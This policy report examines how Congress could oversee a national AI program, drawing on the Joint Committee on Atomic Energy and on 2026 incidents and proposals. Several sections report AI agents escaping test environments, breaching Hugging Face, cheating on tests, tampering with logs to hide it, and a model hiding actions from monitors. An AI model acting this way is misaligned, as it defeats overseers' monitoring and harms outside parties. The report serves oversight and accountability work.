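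Ban and Hill also found that reported improper payments rose in the year of a hearing, probably because agencies had started looking for them more carefully. Similarly, if an AI program reported more failed safety tests after a hearing, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have begun testing them properly. A committee would need to know how the testing had changed to tell which had happened.

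Concentrating oversight in one committee is also not enough if that committee is weak. Each chamber already had an intelligence committee before the September 11 attacks, but the 9/11 Commission called oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It said the committees lacked power, influence and the ability to sustain their work. The commission proposed replacing them with either a joint committee modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or one committee in each chamber that would both write the laws governing the intelligence agencies and control their funding.

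## How did a single committee oversee atomic energy?

From 1946 to 1977, Congress gave most of its authority over nuclear weapons and nuclear power to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It is the obvious precedent for a joint committee on AI. Its members knew more about a secret program than almost any legislators before or since. Most of them also wanted nuclear power to grow quickly, which affected how they handled its dangers.

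### Why Congress created it

Congress's first fight over atomic energy after the war was partly about which committee should handle the bill. In October 1945, the Truman administration sent Congress a War Department bill that would have given the military a large role. It went to the House Military Affairs Committee, which soon approved it. Several senators objected that sending it to their own Military Affairs Committee would imply that atomic energy was only for war. The Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, who wrote a rival bill. That bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the joint committee to oversee it.

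Members of Congress hardly debated the creation of the joint committee. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) finds the best clues to their reasons in the earlier debate on the special committee. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had argued that a large committee would scatter responsibility, and that the executive branch would more readily trust a small one with secrets. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who later expanded their 1961 study of the joint committee into the book *Government of the Atom*, suggested that the idea also came from the wartime practice of confiding in a few committee leaders.

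### How its powers worked together

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. It received every bill relating primarily to atomic energy, civilian or military. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could report bills, and it sent the same text to both chambers. If they passed different versions, the committee's own members negotiated the compromise. They had to do this for only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills between 1958 and 1977.

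The AEC also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954, Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. Senator Stuart Symington learned how much this access mattered when he joined the committee in 1971, after 18 years on Armed Services without finding out how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them.

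Members had time to learn the subject because a seat on the committee did not count against their other assignments and many stayed for years. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who had run a menswear shop and never finished high school, served on it from 1946 to 1974. He became known as "Mr. Atomic Energy", according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history that the AEC's successor agency sponsored. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks.

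The AEC could not get around the committee by turning to a friendlier one, as an agency with several overseers might. Only the Appropriations committees had comparable influence over it.

In 1958 the committee used this position to overrule President Eisenhower. The administration had not asked for a new plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, but committee members knew how much plutonium the military wanted and put $145 million for the reactor in the AEC's authorization bill. Eisenhower objected but signed the bill, and the reactor ran from 1963 to 1987. Local interests also helped, since one of the reactor's main supporters was Senator Henry Jackson of Washington.

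That same year, the committee's senators agreed to confirm John McCone as AEC chairman only after he promised to follow the committee's general approach. He later supported the committee's programs even when they conflicted with the president's budget policy.

The committee's influence depended on more than its legal powers. It had most of those powers from the start, but Green and Rosenthal found it fairly passive until late 1949. The intelligence committees have had the same right to information since the 1970s, yet the 9/11 Commission found them weak. The joint committee also needed its members to agree. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without the committee's consent. The committee's members disagreed about whether to object, and Ray prevailed.

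### Promoting reactors while overseeing their safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate the industry. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how the agency tried to protect the public without making rules so strict that they would hold the industry back.

The committee often wanted the AEC to promote nuclear power harder, when it could have corrected for this conflict of interest. In 1956, Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build six reactors of different designs, and the House narrowly defeated the bill. According to Walker, the committee also frequently complained that the AEC's licensing procedures slowed the industry.

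Even so, the committee did some of its best safety work that year. In June 1956, the AEC's outside safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to conclude that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit in August, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair, asked for the advisers' report. The AEC offered it only if he kept it confidential, and he refused.

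#### Accident studies and the Price-Anderson Act

The companies also wanted protection from lawsuits, since private insurers would cover only $60 million for an accident. At the committee's request, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate how bad an accident could be. The lab's 1957 report assumed a reactor about 30 miles from a large city. The worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, although the experts consulted thought such an accident extremely unlikely.

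Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, another committee member. The government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the act capped the companies' liability at the combined total of $560 million, which was 8 percent of the property damage in the worst case. Supporters could reply that without the law there might have been no industry, and that victims of a bankrupt power company might have collected even less.

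The act also addressed what had gone wrong near Detroit by requiring the safety advisers to review every power reactor application, making their reports public and requiring a public hearing on each license. Anderson was already feuding with the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and preferred government reactors to private ones, so safety was probably not his only motive. The new rules were still valuable because outsiders could use them without the committee's help.

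The committee was less demanding when the law came up for renewal. In 1964 and 1965, the AEC updated the Brookhaven study for the much larger reactors that companies were ordering. The worst case in its working papers was about 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the papers, but its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the committee that the consequences could be worse than the 1957 estimates. Congress extended the act in 1965. The AEC released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The committee had a legal right to the figures in 1965 and could have pressed the AEC to publish them.

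#### Radiation limits

The committee's record on radiation was also mixed. In 1957 and 1959, a subcommittee led by Holifield held long public hearings on fallout from bomb tests, where scientists disagreed about dangers that the AEC had played down. Expert groups lowered their recommended exposure limits in those years, partly because of public concern, and the AEC adopted the lower limits.

By 1969 the challenge came from two scientists at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who argued that the radiation limit for the general population was ten times too high. They eventually estimated that 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year if every American received the full permitted dose, though actual doses from reactors were far lower. Gofman raised the issue before a Senate subcommittee on pollution in November 1969, and both men testified to the joint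 committee the following January. Holifield was hostile and generally accused critics of nuclear power of "scare tactics". Seaborg resisted pressure to punish the two scientists.

In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel put the most likely figure at about 6,000 deaths, far below the critics' estimate, but agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. By then the AEC had proposed that new plants keep the dose at their boundaries to about 1 percent of the existing limit for an individual. The critics had exaggerated the danger, but they had a reasonable case for tighter limits, and the committee's leaders were slow to take it seriously.

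#### The emergency cooling dispute

If a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt even after the chain reaction stops. Emergency systems are supposed to flood the core before that happens. They became essential in the late 1960s, because reactors had grown so large that engineers could no longer assume the containment building would hold melted fuel. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core.

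The tests showed that the AEC's computer predictions were unreliable, but not that the systems would fail, because the test equipment differed from a real reactor in important ways. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, and the Union of Concerned Scientists and local groups attacked them in the license hearings that Congress had provided for. That pressure led the AEC to hold a national hearing, which ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. Some of the AEC's own experts testified that they had doubts. The final rules lowered the maximum permitted fuel temperature in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and set stricter requirements for the calculations companies had to submit.

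The joint committee did not lead this inquiry. It strongly supported the AEC's new breeder reactor, which competed for money with safety research on ordinary reactors. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled in his 1994 memoir that Holifield told him in 1972 it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his job soon afterwards. His account is one side of a private conversation, written two decades later, but it fits Holifield's public attitude to critics.

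Other members did more, including Senator John Pastore, the chair in 1971–72, who asked for a broader assessment of accident risks. His request led to a 1975 study that estimated both the probability and the consequences of accidents. Regulators later withdrew their endorsement of the study's summary because it understated the uncertainty. The committee also held public hearings on reactor safety in 1973 and 1974.

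Across these cases, the committee was toughest on safety when its leaders already distrusted the AEC, as Anderson did in 1956. According to Walker, criticism of the committee and the AEC drew them closer together as public opposition grew after the mid-1960s. When the committee shared the agency's goals, it had full access to the agency's safety information but less reason to use it against the agency.

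### Why Congress abolished it

By the early 1970s, the committee's critics could turn to the courts and to other committees. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had not properly considered the environmental effects of reactors, which a new law required it to do. Members of other committees wanted a say in nuclear policy, and the committee's control of information caused resentment. In July 1974 the committee voted to give Congress an annual report on nuclear weapons and international atomic matters. According to a file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members felt inadequately informed.

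Congress then abolished the AEC. Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies took over in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became responsible for safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Energy Department, took the research and weapons work. Holifield himself sponsored the House bill and also chaired the House Government Operations Committee. That committee handled reorganizations, so the joint committee did not control the bill that abolished the agency it oversaw.

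The joint committee lost influence in the House at the same time. In October 1974, the House made its Interior Committee responsible for reviewing civilian nuclear energy. Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976. Four of the joint committee's five Democratic senators left Congress after that year's elections. In January 1977, the House transferred the joint committee's legislative jurisdiction to other committees, and the Senate soon did the same. *Public Law 95-110* (1977), which President Carter signed in September, formally abolished the joint committee.

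| Subject | House committees in 1977 | Senate committees in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and other military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Civilian research and development | Science and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Regulation of nuclear plants | Interior; Interstate and Foreign Commerce | Environment and Public Works |
| Exports and the spread of nuclear weapons | International Relations | Foreign Relations; Governmental Affairs |

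The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is weak evidence about which system was better. It happened under the new arrangement, but the plant was designed and mostly built while the joint committee existed. Many of those who wanted to abolish the committee also wanted less nuclear power, so the committee lost partly because of disagreement over nuclear policy.

Congress kept its right to information under the 1977 law, which requires the energy secretary to keep the committees with jurisdiction over the secretary's functions "fully and currently informed" of the department's activities. The wording is not limited to nuclear work, so the House Science Committee could cite it to demand safety results from the Genesis Mission, though the department might argue that a clause in the Atomic Energy Act covers only atomic energy.

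### Would the model work for AI?

The joint committee shows that legislators without technical training can learn a difficult, secret subject if they have years to study it, expert staff and a legal right to the facts. A similar committee for an AI program could avoid some of the problems of briefing only four or eight members who cannot consult anyone. But its members might also come to see the program's success as their own. Party leaders could reduce that risk by appointing some skeptics and limiting terms, though the committee would lose some expertise.

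Ownership is the biggest difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI now. The 1946 act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) all the government's atomic weapons and facilities and made the production of nuclear fuel a government monopoly. Contractors did most of the work, employing about 135,000 people in 1952 compared with the AEC's 6,700, but the AEC owned the plants and controlled the secret information. Private companies now build the leading AI models, so a committee that oversaw only a federal program could understand that program fully without knowing what the most capable models could do. It would also need authority over the companies, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was weakest when overseeing a private industry that it wanted to see grow.

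One committee would also find it harder to keep sole jurisdiction over AI. Few members of Congress knew or cared much about atomic energy, the Congressional Research Service notes, so they usually followed the joint committee's advice. AI affects schools, jobs, medicine and the military, and many committees already handle parts of it.

The same party always held the majority in both chambers while the joint committee existed. If different parties controlled the chambers, a committee with the same membership rules could split nine to nine. The joint committee could also veto an agency's decisions in some cases, which a new committee could not do because of the *Chadha* ruling.

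Congress could still require an agency to certify to a committee that it has met a condition before it acts. A bill described in another file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library barred most air shipments of plutonium until the Energy Research and Development Administration certified to the joint committee that it had a container able to survive the crash and explosion of a high-flying aircraft. A law for a national AI program could similarly forbid the use of a new model until its managers certified that it had passed specified tests, but the committee would need its own experts to judge whether the tests were good enough.

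## Who would answer for safety in a national AI program?

Requiring a program to certify that its models have passed their tests doesn't settle what happens when a test misses a fault. The program's director would have to deal with the fault, and Congress would have to make sure the director did. To do that, Congress would have to learn that there is a problem, understand it, decide who must act, and check that they did. If Congress fails at any of these, the fault can remain.

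### How divided committees could fail at each task

Suppose the Defense Department builds the program's models and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tests them. The Armed Services committees oversee the Defense Department, the Defense appropriations subcommittees set its budget, and House Science and Senate Commerce oversee CAISI. Suppose CAISI then finds that a new model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it.

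House Science might learn of the result first, because its staff talk to CAISI regularly. But if the Defense Department had classified it, the committee might have no right to see it. Armed Services could demand the result, but only if it knew the result existed. The appropriators might notice only that the schedule had slipped.

Each committee would also understand a different part of the problem. House Science's staff might know how reliable that kind of test is, Armed Services' staff might know which military networks the model was about to be connected to, and the appropriators might know how much a six-month delay would cost. Deciding whether to delay the model takes all of that knowledge.

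CAISI could not order the Defense Department to stop. Armed Services could write a ban into the next NDAA, the appropriators could withhold money for the next model, and House Science could hold a hearing. But each might leave the job to the others, as the committees in Gailmard's model do when an audit is expensive. The department could also assure each committee that another was handling the matter.

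Checking a fix is the easiest task to neglect. If the department reported months later that it had retrained the model, only a new test would show whether the retraining had worked. By then the publicity would be over, and any condition on the year's funding might have expired. Armed Services does not oversee the office that could run the test, and House Science does not oversee the department that holds the model.

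### One incident under four lead agencies

The choice of lead agency would affect all four tasks. Suppose that during a test, the program's model gets onto the internet through an unknown software flaw, enters a private company's network and copies some files. Nobody ordered this, and the program's staff notice four days later.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 gives agencies seven days to tell Congress about a "major" security incident, a deadline that could apply to any agency leading the program. The notice goes to House Oversight, House Homeland Security, House Science, Senate Homeland Security, Senate Commerce, and the committees that authorize and fund the agency.

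Congress wrote that law mainly for attacks on the government's own systems. A model's escape would probably count as an incident, because the law's definition includes violations of security policy. But the agency itself decides whether an incident is major, following guidance from the White House budget office. That guidance has generally not covered national security systems, where most classified work would run.

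The table assumes that the Defense Department and the NSA run the program in secret and that the two civilian agencies run it openly.

| Lead agency | Who must be told, and when | Who could hold a public hearing | Who could cut the funding | Who might never know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, as a special access program | No clear duty to report the incident; Armed Services and Appropriations get yearly reports that need not mention failures | Armed Services, on whatever the department declassifies | Defense appropriations subcommittees | Intelligence and the civilian committees; in a waived program, most of Armed Services too |
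| NSA | The intelligence committees, generally within 14 days if the agency considers it a significant failure | Intelligence, on whatever the agency declassifies | Defense appropriations subcommittees | The civilian committees, and perhaps Armed Services |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | The committees with jurisdiction, with no deadline; within seven days if the incident is major | House Science, Energy and Commerce, Senate Energy | Energy and Water Development subcommittees | Armed Services and Intelligence, unless the news becomes public |
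| Commerce Department's NIST | The committees listed in the 2014 law, within seven days if the incident is major; otherwise no clear duty | House Science, Senate Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees | Armed Services and Intelligence, unless the news becomes public |

House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security could hold a hearing in any of these cases, provided they knew about the incident.

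The Defense Department's 48-hour reporting rule for its most sensitive cyber operations covers those the military intends to carry out. A department lawyer could argue that an intrusion nobody ordered was not an operation, so the department might never have to report an accidental break-in, even though it would have to report a deliberate one.

The NSA's duty to report illegal activities might not apply, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access and exempts lawfully authorized intelligence work. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators in September 2026 that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal laws that require proof of human intent (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agency could therefore conclude that nobody had broken the law, and it would then have to report only the failures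 it considers significant.

The Energy Department has the broadest duty to inform Congress, since the 1977 law requires its secretary to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed". The law sets no deadline, though, so the secretary could wait for an internal investigation to finish. The Commerce Department has no equally broad duty. If the NNSA ran the program in secret, its position would be close to the Defense Department's.

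No committee could stop the program's funding within days, whichever of these agencies ran it, because canceling funds during the year requires a new law. The quickest step appropriators could take would be to refuse a request to move more money into the program.

None of these reporting duties requires anyone to notify the company whose network the model entered. The company might detect the break-in without learning who was responsible. If it was a secret federal program, the company would probably complain to law enforcement or its representative in Congress, and both might be unaware of the program.

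The company would also find it hard to sue. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the law allowing injury suits against the federal government does not permit strict liability claims. Unless Congress changed that law, a strict liability rule for private developers would not cover a federal program.

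### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

A dispute in June 2026 shows how the executive branch can make a decision about AI without involving Congress. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

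The department cited a national security concern without saying what it was. It later turned out to involve a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, quoted in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, 2026). Gillibrand, who sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, wrote it with Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner. They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but said it must keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers Congress delegated to it, such as export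 controls. They asked which legal authorities it was relying on and what standards it used to judge a model a security risk.

Their letter also came amid questions about Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. A voluntary review does not clearly require a company to report a problem, and the order to Anthropic showed that the government could still impose restrictions without such a requirement.

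The copy of the senators' letter that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office (2026) released is addressed to six officials: the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Senators often address letters widely, so this is only mild evidence of confusion about who is responsible. Still, the six officials fall under the jurisdiction of several committees, and an official questioned by one committee could say that another of the six had made the decision.

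The letter is good evidence that five senators felt uninformed, but it doesn't show that the administration briefed nobody in Congress. Some members could also do more than write a letter, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 entitles the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction to information the department obtains under it. If the order relied on the act, Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, could have requested Anthropic's submissions.

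That right helps only a member who knows what to request. Anthropic's customers noticed the June order at once because their models stopped working. If the government restricted a model inside its own classified program, there would be no customers to notice.

### What Congress obtained after the break-ins

The hypothetical incident resembles a real one from the same summer. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it suspected was the work of an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken out of a test environment and carried out the intrusion. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

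The first formal request by committee leaders was bipartisan. On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), set no deadline, though the announcement three days later asked for the briefing as soon as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

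Members of the minority could only send letters. On August 10, 19 House members asked Speaker Johnson to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. His spokesman did not respond to questions about the request, according to MeriTalk. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that 29 members sent OpenAI 23 numbered questions the same day, and 22 wrote to Anthropic.

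In their questions to OpenAI, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), these members of Congress in effect had to ask a company what the executive branch already knew. They asked when OpenAI had learned of the break-in, whether anyone had disconnected its monitoring, and how often its models had exceeded their permissions in the past year. They also asked which of those events OpenAI had reported to any government body.

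OpenAI replied by pointing to a talk at a security conference, a blog post and outside researchers' assessments, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. These sources were public, so the members could have found most of the answer themselves.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began investigating OpenAI and gave it until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, so the investigation shows how far a committee with general authority can extend its oversight to a new subject. Hawley objected that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He also accused it of giving outside investigators too little access to information and demanded internal communications (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI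 answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined the subcommittee's invitation. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had planned to discuss lawmakers' cybersecurity concerns on a visit to Washington in July. An executive can choose private meetings over sworn public testimony unless a committee issues a subpoena.

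The best information at the hearing came from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. METR had already published the main figures in August, but the hearing put them on the record and let senators ask about their significance.

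Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. The Next Web wrote in August that the companies had disclosed every incident themselves and no regulator had caught one. But the members noted in their letter to OpenAI that a government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, had disclosed two unauthorized actions by OpenAI's models during cybersecurity testing. The institute could report them because it was running tests itself.

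Members of Congress also disagreed about who should act:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using AI agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.
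- Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported.

These measures could work together, but each would give a different office the main job, and several committees would oversee those offices.

OpenAI had asked Congress to require notice when a model gets around its controls, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Writing in Tech Policy Press, the advocacy group Public Citizen also called for mandatory incident reporting. Since the company and its critics both want a reporting rule, the remaining arguments are probably about details, such as who receives the reports and whether the public sees them.

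The weakest part of the response has been checking whether companies keep their promises. House Homeland Security scheduled another hearing on frontier AI for December 10. The committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, none from an AI developer. The hearing's title concerns the country's readiness for a major incident, which is a reasonable subject, but outside experts can't say whether OpenAI made the changes it promised. The committee had already requested testimony from Anthropic and Google in November 2025, after a Chinese operation misused an Anthropic model, according to its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

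Congress would have more power over a federal program than it had over these companies, because the program would need money every year and its officials would have other reasons to stay on good terms with committees. But Congress would lose some of its sources of information. In 2026 it learned a great deal from a victim that went public, rival companies that reviewed their own tests, and outside researchers who published their findings, and a classified program might have none of these.

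### Who in Congress could understand the tests?

Even a prompt and honest report is of little use to a committee that can't interpret it. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) reported that the House and Senate had several thousand fewer staff than in the 1980s, and that few had technical expertise. The House Science Committee's staff shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016. These figures are dated for AI policy, and committees may have hired specialists since. By comparison, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff for a single subject.

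Members also divide their attention among many AI issues. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee. Members raised chatbots' access to government data, fake pornography, AI in the war with Iran, energy use and human extinction. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible limits in place.

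Congress once had an office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office could study secret military technology. In 1984 it published a study in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, found little prospect that space-based weapons could provide a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles. The Pentagon wanted the study withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. A similar office could tell members whether an AI program's safety tests supported its director's claims.

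Critics said the office was slow and duplicated work that others could do. In 1995 the new Republican majorities stopped funding it while cutting Congress's own budget, but they did not repeal the law that created it.

GAO, Congress's auditor, now does part of that work. It set up a division for science and technology assessment in 2019, published an accountability framework for federal AI systems in 2021, and has since studied how companies train generative AI. GAO would be well suited to checking whether the Energy Department had tested a model as promised, because it can return to the same program for years.

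GAO has much less power over intelligence agencies than over other agencies. It can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The Justice Department argued in 1988 that Congress meant the intelligence committees, not GAO, to review such work. A later intelligence directive tells agencies to generally cooperate with GAO but lets them withhold information about core intelligence activities. If the NSA led the program, GAO might be able to audit the program's contracts and staffing but not its model's test results.

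Members can also consult outside experts in private. IAPP reported that Senator Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for colleagues in September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and with Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Such experts can explain in general how AI systems fail, but they can't assess a classified model unless the program gives them access.

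### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general are closer to the work and have a legal right to most agency records. Their freedom to audit also depends on which agency leads the program. The defense secretary can block an inspector general's audit to protect intelligence or military operations, though Congress must then receive notice. The heads of the intelligence agencies have similar powers, but the energy and commerce secretaries do not.

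An inspector general also depends on the president to keep the job. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Employees may know about a fault before any auditor does. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) hearing page links to a whistleblower form, and the House Homeland Security Committee has one too. An engineer at a civilian laboratory could legally use such a form to share unclassified information. Federal law protects most employees of civilian contractors from retaliation when they tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

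An engineer on a classified intelligence program would have to follow a narrower path under a 1998 law:

1. The engineer reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report appears credible.
3. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not forward the report, the engineer may contact those committees directly, but must first give notice and follow security instructions.

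The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency could say that a disagreement over whether a model was safe enough to use fell under that exclusion. A complaint can also be held up before it reaches Congress. In 2019, an acting Director of National Intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and the administration released it after a public dispute.

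Employees of private companies have had an easier way to get attention. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Hawley's letter to OpenAI that week cited recent warnings from AI researchers. If Coxon had worked on a classified program, publicly disclosing its secrets could have been a crime.

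### Would internal controls matter more than Congress?

One could reasonably object that Congress is too slow and too far from the work to keep a model safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days, but Hawley's hearing came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Only people inside a program, with working monitors and the authority to stop a test, could have stopped such an incident early. The executive branch can also move faster than Congress. In June, a Commerce Department order took two models offline within hours.

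Technical limits strengthen this argument. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told the September hearing that some models already reason in ways people can't fully read, and that researchers have no reliable way to monitor them. Rearranging committees would not solve that problem. Adding another hundred good testers might make a program safer than giving another committee access to its secrets would.

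But the 2026 record also gives reason for caution about relying on internal controls. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for the tests. According to the members' letter, Reuters reported earlier cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected. Hawley said it was reckless of the company not to take stronger action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. The Commerce Department issued its order quickly, but officials needed eighteen days to undo restrictions over what the senators described as a narrow problem.

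Congress can do little during an incident, but it could decide beforehand who may stop a test, how soon the program must report an escape, and which committees must receive the report. It could also require testers who don't work for the program's director, which is close to the independent evaluation Hobbhahn recommended. An administration could adopt the same rules by executive order, probably sooner, but it could also drop them without telling anyone if they delayed a model it wanted.

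## What changes to the committee system have been proposed?

In the autumn of 2026, several Democrats called for a new committee devoted to AI, although Congress could set rules for testing and reporting through its existing committees. They mostly cited the dangers of private companies' models and AI's effects on the public, so their plans leave unspecified much of what a committee would need to oversee a national AI program, especially a secret one.

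### Proposals for a select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to both Senate leaders after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He asked them to establish a select committee at the start of the next Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Both parties would share its membership and leadership. The committee would have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations". Its subjects would include national security, jobs, children's safety, elections and energy.

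In his announcement, Gallego doesn't give the committee's size or an end date, or say whether its members could see classified programs. The word "recommendations" suggests other committees would still write the bills, but he doesn't confirm this. If the Senate doesn't adopt the proposal, reportedly S. Res. 918, before it expires on January 3, Gallego would have to introduce it again.

*Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reported that Gallego was still calling for a single Senate committee in late November, this time to speed up technology legislation. A committee that could only make recommendations might not speed up legislation much, because a standing committee would still have to take up each bill.

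Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on September 29. He wanted it to coordinate AI policy because the technology was moving faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the job, to "consider" a select committee that would "complement" the existing ones. The letter, as released by Hickenlooper's office, does not specify the committee's membership, powers, access to secrets or duration. Hickenlooper also argues that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust, an argument that is unlikely to win Republican votes for it.

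In September, IAPP, citing Politico, reported that House Democrats were preparing their own plan for a select committee with subpoena power in case they won the chamber. Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster were leading the effort, and Hakeem Jeffries was reportedly open to it.

### Proposals for a joint committee

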